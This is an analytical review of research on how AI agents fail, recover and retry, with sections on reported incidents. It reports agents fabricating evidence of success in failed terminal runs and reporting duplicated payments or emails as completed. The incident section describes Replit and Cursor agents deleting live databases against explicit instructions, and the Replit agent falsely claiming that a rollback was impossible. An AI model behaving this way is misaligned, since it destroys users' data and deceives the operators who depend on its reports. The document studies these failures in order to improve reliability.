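*Failure as a Process* (July 2026) is the largest study of this kind on terminal tasks. It covers 1,794 runs by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run and settled the final labels. The two agreed with each other far more often than Yu and colleagues' annotators did, perhaps partly because they started from the same draft labels.

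For each of the 1,184 failed runs, the annotators marked the decisive error, lock-in (the step after which they saw no way to recover correctly) and the first visible sign of trouble.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and change into its folder with "cd". The command printed nothing and left the agent where it was, but the agent took the lack of output to mean it had worked, which was the decisive error. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, when the agent began setting up the site in the wrong folder. It wrote every page there without seeing an error. At step 23 it tried to add the pages to git and got an error message that the folder was not a repository.

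| Event | Median step in failed runs |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The first two medians are five steps apart, but the median window between a decisive error and lock-in is only one step. The two figures can differ because the median of the gaps doesn't have to equal the gap between the medians, and the windows vary widely. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the decisive error itself, so there was no window, while in about 20% the window lasted more than ten steps.

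The researchers attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to misuse of information the agent already had, and 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to create a folder with "sudo", a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The reply was "sudo: not found", which means only that the program isn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually built the folder in the wrong place.

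### Successful and unsuccessful repairs

Errors are normal in successful runs too, 71% of which recovered from at least one. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. The researchers suggest limiting how long an agent spends on a repair, but a five-step limit would cut off up to half of the successful recoveries. Failed repairs also tend to be longer because they can continue until the agent gives up or runs out of steps, while a successful repair ends when the problem is fixed.

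Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. This is the main evidence for the paper's conclusion that acting on a signal matters more than receiving one.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A successful run never locks in, so the agent has the whole run to respond. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the first visible sign often appears after it. If lock-in came at step 6, GPT-5 could not have responded in time to git's message at step 23. A fairer comparison would use signals that left the agent the same amount of time to respond.

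### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. The annotators sorted the runs by what the agent mostly did next:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
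| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

In 68% of the steps after lock-in, agents either try to fix the wrong problem or repeat a failed approach. More attempts do little good if the agent has misdiagnosed the error. Checking their work is less clearly wasteful, because an agent that finds a fault can at least report it.

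Agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs (about 308), including runs where it was not the main behaviour. If all 610 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, about a third of those 918 claims would be false, without counting claims from agents that were honestly mistaken. A developer who relies on the agent's own report would therefore miss many failures.

The researchers conclude that fabrication is a response to an unrecoverable failure rather than its cause, because 84% of it began at or after lock-in. This is plausible but less certain than it sounds. More than half of a typical failed run comes after lock-in, so much of any behaviour would begin there by chance. The annotators may also have placed lock-in at the step where fabrication began, because an agent that starts inventing results has stopped repairing the error.

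Stopping doomed runs early would save many steps if an operator could identify them. In a test of this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run and judged whether the run had already locked in. When it answered yes, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

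### Measuring the chance of success at each step

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's chances of success changed during failed runs. The study ran a simple coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent used the open model Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking off and a limit of 100 steps.

To restart a run from step t, the researchers re-executed its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and checked that each gave the recorded result. They then gave the agent its recorded history up to that step and let it continue with a new random seed. The task's tests determined whether it succeeded. The researchers left out about a quarter of the runs because they could not reproduce them exactly.

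The prefix value is the agent's chance of success from that point:

V(hₜ) = P(success | history hₜ, agent, B − t steps left)

Here B is the step limit. The drop at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

V equals the agent's normal success rate p on the task at the start of a run and zero at the end of a failed run, so the drops in a failed run add up to p. If p is 50% and one step lowers V from 40% to 10%, that step accounts for 60% of the total loss. A negative drop means the agent's chance of success rose, as it would after a partial recovery.

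Shen and colleagues define the decisive step as the one where this particular agent's chance of success drops the most. It differs from the decisive error in a transcript because the action may look fine to a reader.

An agent may also do better by starting over. Let R(x, b) be the chance that a fresh attempt at task x succeeds within b steps. The rule is to restart at the first step where

R(x, B − t) − V(hₜ) ≥ 0.10

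so a fresh attempt with the remaining steps must be at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing.

The point of no return is the earliest step from which the 95% upper confidence limit on V stays at or below 15%. If 24 continuations from a step all fail, the limit is about 10% and the step qualifies. If one of the 24 succeeds, the limit is 19% and it doesn't.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies a similar method to a model that controls a simulated robot, but runs only four continuations from each point. All four fail about 6% of the time even when the true chance of success is 50%, so four failures at a single point are weak evidence that the model can no longer recover. The study partly makes up for this by requiring the results to be just as bad at every later point it tests.

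### A worked curve

In one task, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. It read the code for the relevant class at step 5. At step 6 it decided that the spacing must be handled by a different class and searched for that one instead. These are some of the measured values from that run:

| After step | Successful continuations | Estimated V |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 of 32 | 28% |
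| 6 | 0 of 32 | 0% |
| 17 | 1 of 16 | 6% |
| 49 | 0 of 16 | 0% |

The drop at step 6 is 28 points, although the action was a harmless file search. The agent's belief about where the bug was had changed.

Two of the eight original attempts at this task succeeded, so Shen and colleagues estimate that a fresh start has a 25% chance of success. After step 5, continuing has a 28% chance, 3 points higher than restarting, so the agent should continue. After step 6, the chance of success from continuing falls to 0%, which makes restarting 25 points better, so the agent should restart.

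The 25% success rate for fresh attempts is probably too high. In the study's other tests, 16 fresh starts on this task from the beginning of the same run all failed, and one of eight real restarts succeeded. Including these, 3 of 32 fresh attempts succeeded, or about 9%. Restarting would still have been better than continuing, but by slightly less than the ten percentage points the rule requires.

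A run on the mathematics library SymPy went wrong more slowly. The agent succeeded in 6 of 8 continuations from step 5 and 20 of 32 from step 7, where it formed a mistaken idea about the bug. Its chance of success then fell over about twenty steps, and it passed the point of no return at step 28. The restart rule would have stopped it at step 17.

### How runs are lost

Shen and colleagues built curves like these for 47 failed runs. They call a failure a cliff if the largest drop makes up at least half of the total decline, and erosion otherwise. Seventeen were cliffs and 30 were erosion, so in most of these failures there may be no single step at which the task was lost.

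The decisive step came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. Annotators of terminal runs also placed the decisive error early, at a median of step 7 in runs with a median length of 27 steps. But Qi and colleagues found that critical errors in the customer-service and coding runs they annotated often came in the middle or later, and they suggest that agents on those tasks gather information for longer before making an important decision.

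The agent was reading at the decisive step in 81% of cases, but reading made up 75% of all steps, so this is weak evidence that reading steps are especially likely to be decisive. Only 6% of decisive steps were edits, which fits the idea that the agent had often settled on the wrong explanation before it changed any code.

The exact steps are uncertain even with an average of 331 continuations per run. In simulations based on the measured curves, the method found the right step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The finding that the loss tends to come early is more reliable than the estimated step for any one run.

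These curves also cover only a minority of failures. The agent solved 77 of the 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. The failed runs come from the 21 tasks it solved between two and six times, because the chance of success can't fall much during a run if it was close to zero at the start.

The published counts imply 380 failed runs, of which 224 (59%) came from the 28 tasks the agent never solved. Most of those 224 runs probably had no step at which the agent lost the chance to succeed, because it never had one. *Failure as a Process* marks a decisive error in every failed run, presumably including many on tasks the model could not have solved. Correcting the marked error in those runs might not have changed the outcome.

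### Judges' labels and measured drops

Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to read the failed runs and label the first mistake, using the definition from Rahman and colleagues. They then measured V just before and just after each labeled step. For 66% of the 162 labels, V did not drop. Only seven of the labels fell on the decisive step.

The judges also disagreed with one another. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, including ten successful ones, but no two main judges from different model generations agreed on more than 21, the number for GPT-5.5 and o3. On the Matplotlib run, three judges chose step 17, where the agent first set out the wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth chose step 49, where a test passed.

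The 66% probably overstates how often the judges were wrong, partly because the researchers used as few as 16 continuations on each side of a label. With samples that small, a real drop from 50% to 40% would show up as no drop about a third of the time. In gradual failures, there may also be no single step that causes a large drop, however good the judge is.

A mistake may also leave V unchanged because the agent usually recovers from it. If an agent mistypes a file name, gets an error message and nearly always corrects the name, the mistake is real but has almost no effect on V. This could partly explain why both GPT-6 judges marked mistakes in eight of the ten successful runs. Those answers were wrong under the definition the judges had been given, which counts only mistakes that lead the task astray, but the judges may well have seen real errors from which the agent recovered.

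The labels are still a poor guide to when an agent should restart. Of the 162 labels, 43 came after the point of no return, when the agent had few steps left for a fresh attempt. A human annotator did somewhat better on successful runs, marking at most one of the ten, but V did not drop at five of the ten human labels that the researchers tested.

### What a restart gains

The restart rule raised the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57 when applied to the measured curves. Restarting at the steps the judges labeled lowered the rate by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered it by 0.07, because this also discarded runs that were about to succeed.

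The 0.57 figure relies on the assumption that the rule never restarts a run that would have succeeded. It also comes from calculations on earlier runs, so Shen and colleagues checked it with real restarts. For each of the 30 failed runs that had a restart point, they made eight fresh attempts, each limited to the number of steps the run had left. These attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45%. The estimated success rate for continuing without a restart was 26%.

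Thirteen of the 30 restart points were at step 0, before the agent had done anything. Starting over from step 0 is the same as continuing from it, so any apparent gain in those runs was chance variation between two estimates of the same success rate. The real benefit must come from the other 17 runs, and in some of them it was large. On one Django task, three failed runs had restart points after 2, 6 and 10 steps. Continuing from those points would have succeeded 31% to 38% of the time, while 18 of the 24 fresh attempts (75%) succeeded.

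Measuring a curve takes far too many runs for this rule to be practical in everyday work. With a 44% success rate, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 82% of the time, using about a hundredth as many runs, though the developer would still need a way to recognise the successful attempt. The result is mainly useful for showing how much a good estimate of V would help.

The rule also covers only restarts from the beginning. The Matplotlib agent had a 28% chance of success after step 5, so returning it to that step might have worked better than starting over.

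### Why lock-in isn't proof of impossibility

*Failure as a Process* calls a run "empirically unrecoverable" after lock-in, which means only that the annotators saw no recovery. In the website example, nothing that happened at step 6 prevented the agent from moving its pages into the repository later, and it could probably still have done so at step 23.

Reading only failed runs makes errors look harder to recover from than they were. Suppose 100 runs reach the same state at step 12, and the agent recovers from that state 30% of the time. About 70 runs fail. Annotators who read only those 70 will see no recovery after step 12 and may mark that step as the point of lock-in, although the agent still had a 30% chance of recovering.

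Restarts avoid this problem, but they don't prove that recovery is impossible either. In the Matplotlib run, one continuation succeeded from step 17, eleven steps after the measured point of no return.

V also depends on how many steps the agent has left. If a repair takes 10 steps and the rest of the task takes 25, an agent with 40 steps left can recover and one with 30 can't, even if their files and histories are identical. In Shen and colleagues' main experiment, 31% of continuations ran out of steps. When they gave ten runs the full 100 steps from every restart, the decisive step moved later in four of them, twice to the end of the run. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, 58% of continuations ran out of steps, and the decisive step moved later in all ten runs tested.

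A different agent may also succeed where the first one would fail. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) took 62 failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office. When the original agents resumed these runs from just before their first irreversible action, they succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average. Another model then read each run and replaced one action at a step of its choice, and the original agent continued from there. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points compared with replaying the agent's own action at the same step. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model, but each model could replace only one action per run, so those five may be repairable too.

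This is evidence that the failures were avoidable, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have recovered afterwards, because the replacement takes effect before the original action does any damage.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, separate an error that nobody fixed from one that nobody could fix. They saved 129 points just after agents had made an error in customer-service and app tasks, and looked for a repair before testing any model:

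| Can the error be corrected? | Cases | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 57 | A sequence of permitted actions corrected it |
| No | 15 | The environment's code allows no action that would |
| Unknown | 57 | Neither a repair nor a proof |

For 12 of the 57 repairable errors, none of the 12 models made the correction, even with guidance on how to do it. An annotator who saw only the models' transcripts might have called these errors unrecoverable, although Dokme and colleagues had already repaired them. When the researchers could establish exactly when correction became impossible, the mistaken action itself had made it so, and no later step could have helped.

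### Continuing or rolling back

When an agent has just made an error, the practical choice is often whether to let it continue or take it back to the previous step. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested both options from the same point, with the same number of steps left. The tests used competition mathematics problems on which a small model had made an error, with a larger model taking over from there. The aim was to decide which parts of the small model's attempts to keep for training.

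If c is the success rate when the larger model continues and r is the rate when it first rolls the error back, the labels are:

| Label | Condition | States |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | c ≥ 50% | 65 |
| Irreversible but avoidable | c ≤ 25% and r ≥ 50% | 34 |
| Ambiguous | Anything else | 101 |

The names "recoverable" and "ambiguous" can mislead. A state where continuing works 60% of the time and rolling back works 95% of the time counts as recoverable, although rolling back is clearly better. A state where neither option ever works counts as ambiguous, although the result is clear. In that case, success may have been impossible even before the error.

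For the 34 "irreversible" states, the average of c − r was exactly −1, which means every continuation failed and every rollback succeeded. A split this clean suggests that the researchers made very few attempts from each state, so some of these states may be recoverable. The results also measure recovery by the larger model, and the small model that made the error might do much worse if it had to continue alone.

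Recording only which option won would lose still more information. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two options with success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of winners and ties as two with rates of 20% and 10%, however many times researchers test them. Rolling back could therefore win equally often whether the agent then succeeds 90% of the time or only 20%.

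## Undoing changes made to files and systems

How much of an error an agent can repair depends on what it did. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the error was a wrong step in a mathematics solution, so deleting the step undid it completely. An agent that has emailed a price list to the wrong customer can't undo the error that way.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

| Class | Examples | What the agent can do |
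|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Renaming a folder, editing a file under version control | Restore the earlier state with a command or two |
| Reversible at a cost | Deleting a database that has a backup, charging a card twice | Restore or refund, at the price of time, money or newer data |
| Irreversible | Sending an email, deleting the only copy of a file | Limit the damage, for example with a correction |

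The same action can move from one class to another over time. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, customers on the Core plan can restore a live database to an earlier moment within the past seven days. If an agent deletes a table and the customer notices on day three, the customer can restore it, but the restore also discards whatever the database recorded after the chosen moment. If the customer doesn't notice until day eight, the deletion may be permanent.

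Some harnesses save checkpoints so that they can undo an agent's work. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) points out that one such system, AgentRewind, restores the agent's context and working files but treats calls to outside services as irreversible. RETRACE measures agents' skill at restoring a desktop, but doing so doesn't recall a sent message either.

### How a retry can act twice

Repeating a request that timed out can perform the same action twice. For example, a repeated payment call can charge a customer twice. Similarly, if an agent asks a service to release a new version of a website, and the service starts the release but its reply never arrives, repeating the request starts a second release.

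A careful agent would first check whether the release has started. That works if only the reply went missing, but it can fail if the request itself is still on its way:

| Time | Only the reply is lost | The request is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Agent sends the request and the service starts a release | Agent sends the request |
| 30 s | Agent sees a timeout | Agent sees a timeout |
| 35 s | Agent checks and finds the release | Agent checks and finds nothing |
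| 40 s | Agent moves on | Agent repeats the request and the service starts a release |
| 90 s | | The first request takes effect and the service starts a second release |

The times are invented, except for the 90-second delay, which comes from LIMBO, Li's benchmark. LIMBO simulates six services, including billing, email and software releases, and keeps a record of everything they really did. Li planted faults in these services and counted how often agents duplicated an action. These are the rates for five of the nine models:

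| Model | Faults that a check can resolve | Request delayed | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |

The first column covers lost replies, misleading server errors and half-finished batches. The strongest models handled these almost perfectly, though every task told them to perform each action exactly once. Without that instruction, the rate for six models rose from 12% to 22%.

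The last column is weak evidence about the agents. In those runs, the network delivered one request twice and the agent received an ordinary success message, so it had no error to notice.

The delayed requests are the most interesting case, because checking is what leads the agent astray. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem by itself. If the original request will never take effect, the agent can finish the task only by sending it again, say within time T. Now suppose the original does take effect, after a delay δ, and new records become visible after a further lag λ. Whenever

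δ > T + λ

the agent sees exactly the same thing in both cases before it retries, so it sends the second request in both.

Waiting longer before checking helps if the longest possible delay is known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds prevented duplicates in 99% of runs. When Li let the delay vary between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour's wait prevented duplicates in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

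Agents duplicated actions less often when they had no record to check. Without one, strong models asked a simulated human operator in 87% of cases and duplicated the action in 13%. With an up-to-date record, they duplicated it in 28%, because they trusted the record even though it couldn't show a delayed request. The operator always knew what had happened, which a real colleague might not.

### Making repetition harmless

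An idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request, removes most of this difficulty. The service carries out at most one request with each key, so repeating a request with the same key has no additional effect, even if the first copy arrives late. When Li made every service in LIMBO accept keys, duplicates across four models fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. In the original setup, only two of the eleven kinds of request that needed a key accepted one.

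The agent has to send the key with the first attempt and keep it for the retry. None of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate, compared with 68% of the 56 retries that followed a first attempt without a key.

Some models can also use the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered models a second, unnecessary key after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the valid key every time.

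Harnesses can help or hurt. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, added a program that checks the outside state before it permits a retry, and duplicates fell in every setting they tested. In LIMBO, a similar program made no difference to Claude Opus 5.5, which already checked for itself, and helped the weaker MAI-Code a little. A harness that automatically repeats timed-out requests cut the share of runs that finished the task without a duplicate from 72% to 50%, because it retried before the model saw the timeout.

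Li also looked for extra caution with irreversible actions and found none. After an unclear error, agents repeated an irreversible action without checking in 9.6% of runs and a reversible one in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Going by the published rates, about 85% of the duplicates came from requests that were delayed or delivered twice, so most of these agents probably believed their reports, unlike the agents that annotators found fabricating success in failed terminal runs. An operator who relies on the reports would still miss the second charge or email.

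### What people want from a repair

Removing a duplicate is fairly straightforward, but many repairs involve a choice. An agent that has installed malicious software could stop that program, restore the computer from a backup, or wipe the disk and start again. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people which repairs they preferred, then built a benchmark, BackBench, to test agents on such situations.

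Participants read about an agent that had caused harm, rated two written repair plans on eight qualities and chose between them. The paper reports 1,150 comparisons in some places and 1,130 in others. The first number matches its recruitment figures, 230 people with five comparisons each, and the second is the number used to train a ranking model. The paper does not explain the difference.

The researchers then estimated how each rating affected the odds that a plan would be chosen, holding the other ratings equal. One more point on a five-point scale raised the odds by about 29% for speed and about 28% for focus, but lowered them by about 27% for thoroughness.

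It would be odd if people disliked thorough repairs. Li and colleagues suggest that thorough plans seemed slow or complicated, but speed and focus had separate ratings, so this can't be the whole explanation. Thorough plans may also have scored well on preventing a repeat of the harm, and when ratings overlap, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

People also disagreed a good deal. Two participants rated each of 150 pairs, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If participants chose each plan half the time, the two agreed in about 57% of cases. An agent that follows the average preference will therefore often choose a repair that its user wouldn't have chosen.

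### How agents did on BackBench

BackBench has 50 tasks, made from about 25 harmful starting states, with each state used once with a 15-step limit and once with a 50-step limit. In one state, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company's general chat channel instead of the accounting channel. To repair this well, the agent should delete the message, check who can still open the file, post it in the right channel and tell the people affected. These steps can't undo the disclosure to colleagues who have already read the spreadsheet.

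The instructions describe the harm the agent has done, so BackBench doesn't test whether the agent would notice it. Li and colleagues compared three agents that used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The plain agent started work immediately. The other two first wrote ten repair plans, then followed one chosen by a second model. In one agent, the second model was GPT-4.1, which used the eight qualities to choose. In the other, it was a small model trained on people's choices.

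People watched videos of two agents at a time and chose the better repair. From their choices, the researchers estimate that the version with the trained model would beat the plain agent 67% of the time, and the version with GPT-4.1 would do so 61% of the time. The advantage was clearest with the 15-step limit.

These results don't show how often the plain agent succeeded. Li and colleagues describe its repairs as slow and unsafe, but an agent can remove the harm and still lose a comparison, or repair it poorly and still win. Measuring an absolute recovery rate would require checking each final state.

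The gain may also have little to do with ranking, because both improved versions had a written plan, the plain agent had none, and no version followed a single unranked plan. When people judged the repairs, the trained model beat GPT-4.1's selection only 57% of the time, and the order reversed when GPT-4.1 was the judge. GPT-4.1 may have favoured plans it had picked itself, but the difference between the trained model and GPT-4.1 is small in any case.

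### Agents that deleted data

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses. He had told it to make no changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission.

In a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin wrote that Replit's agent had told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, listed database changes as covered by rollbacks, so the agent could probably have learned this by checking. The next day, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another instruction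 to leave the code alone.

Wrongly telling a user that data is gone can do more harm than the deletion, because the user may stop looking for the files or start rebuilding on top of them. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a second case from that month, in which Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, deleted files belonging to a user who was trying it out. There is much less evidence about this case, and the user has since removed the original post, so it is hard to check what the agent did after the deletion.

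The best-documented case from 2026 happened in April at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane (writing as lifeof_jer) reported that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to the hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone asked for them.

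Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that when Crane asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had guessed, acted without permission and not understood the command. This admission was more useful to Crane than a denial, but it is weak evidence that the agent had noticed the error by itself. It explained itself only after Crane asked, and *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* found that agents sometimes accept blame for mistakes they haven't made.

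Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" in a summary that the site marks as AI-generated. Crane at first described rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data and that it keeps separate disaster backups. Railway could therefore reverse a deletion that had looked permanent to its customer.

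The Replit and PocketOS cases show that an agent can break an explicit instruction and destroy live data, and the Replit case shows that it can be wrong about whether the data is recoverable. They don't show how often either happens. Developers have little reason to post about an agent that deletes a table and restores it a minute later, and newspapers have even less reason to report it. The published accounts also come mostly from the people who lost data and the companies involved, without the full record of the run. Hosting companies could estimate a rate from their logs by counting the destructive commands agents send and how many of those an agent, a user or the company's staff later reverse.
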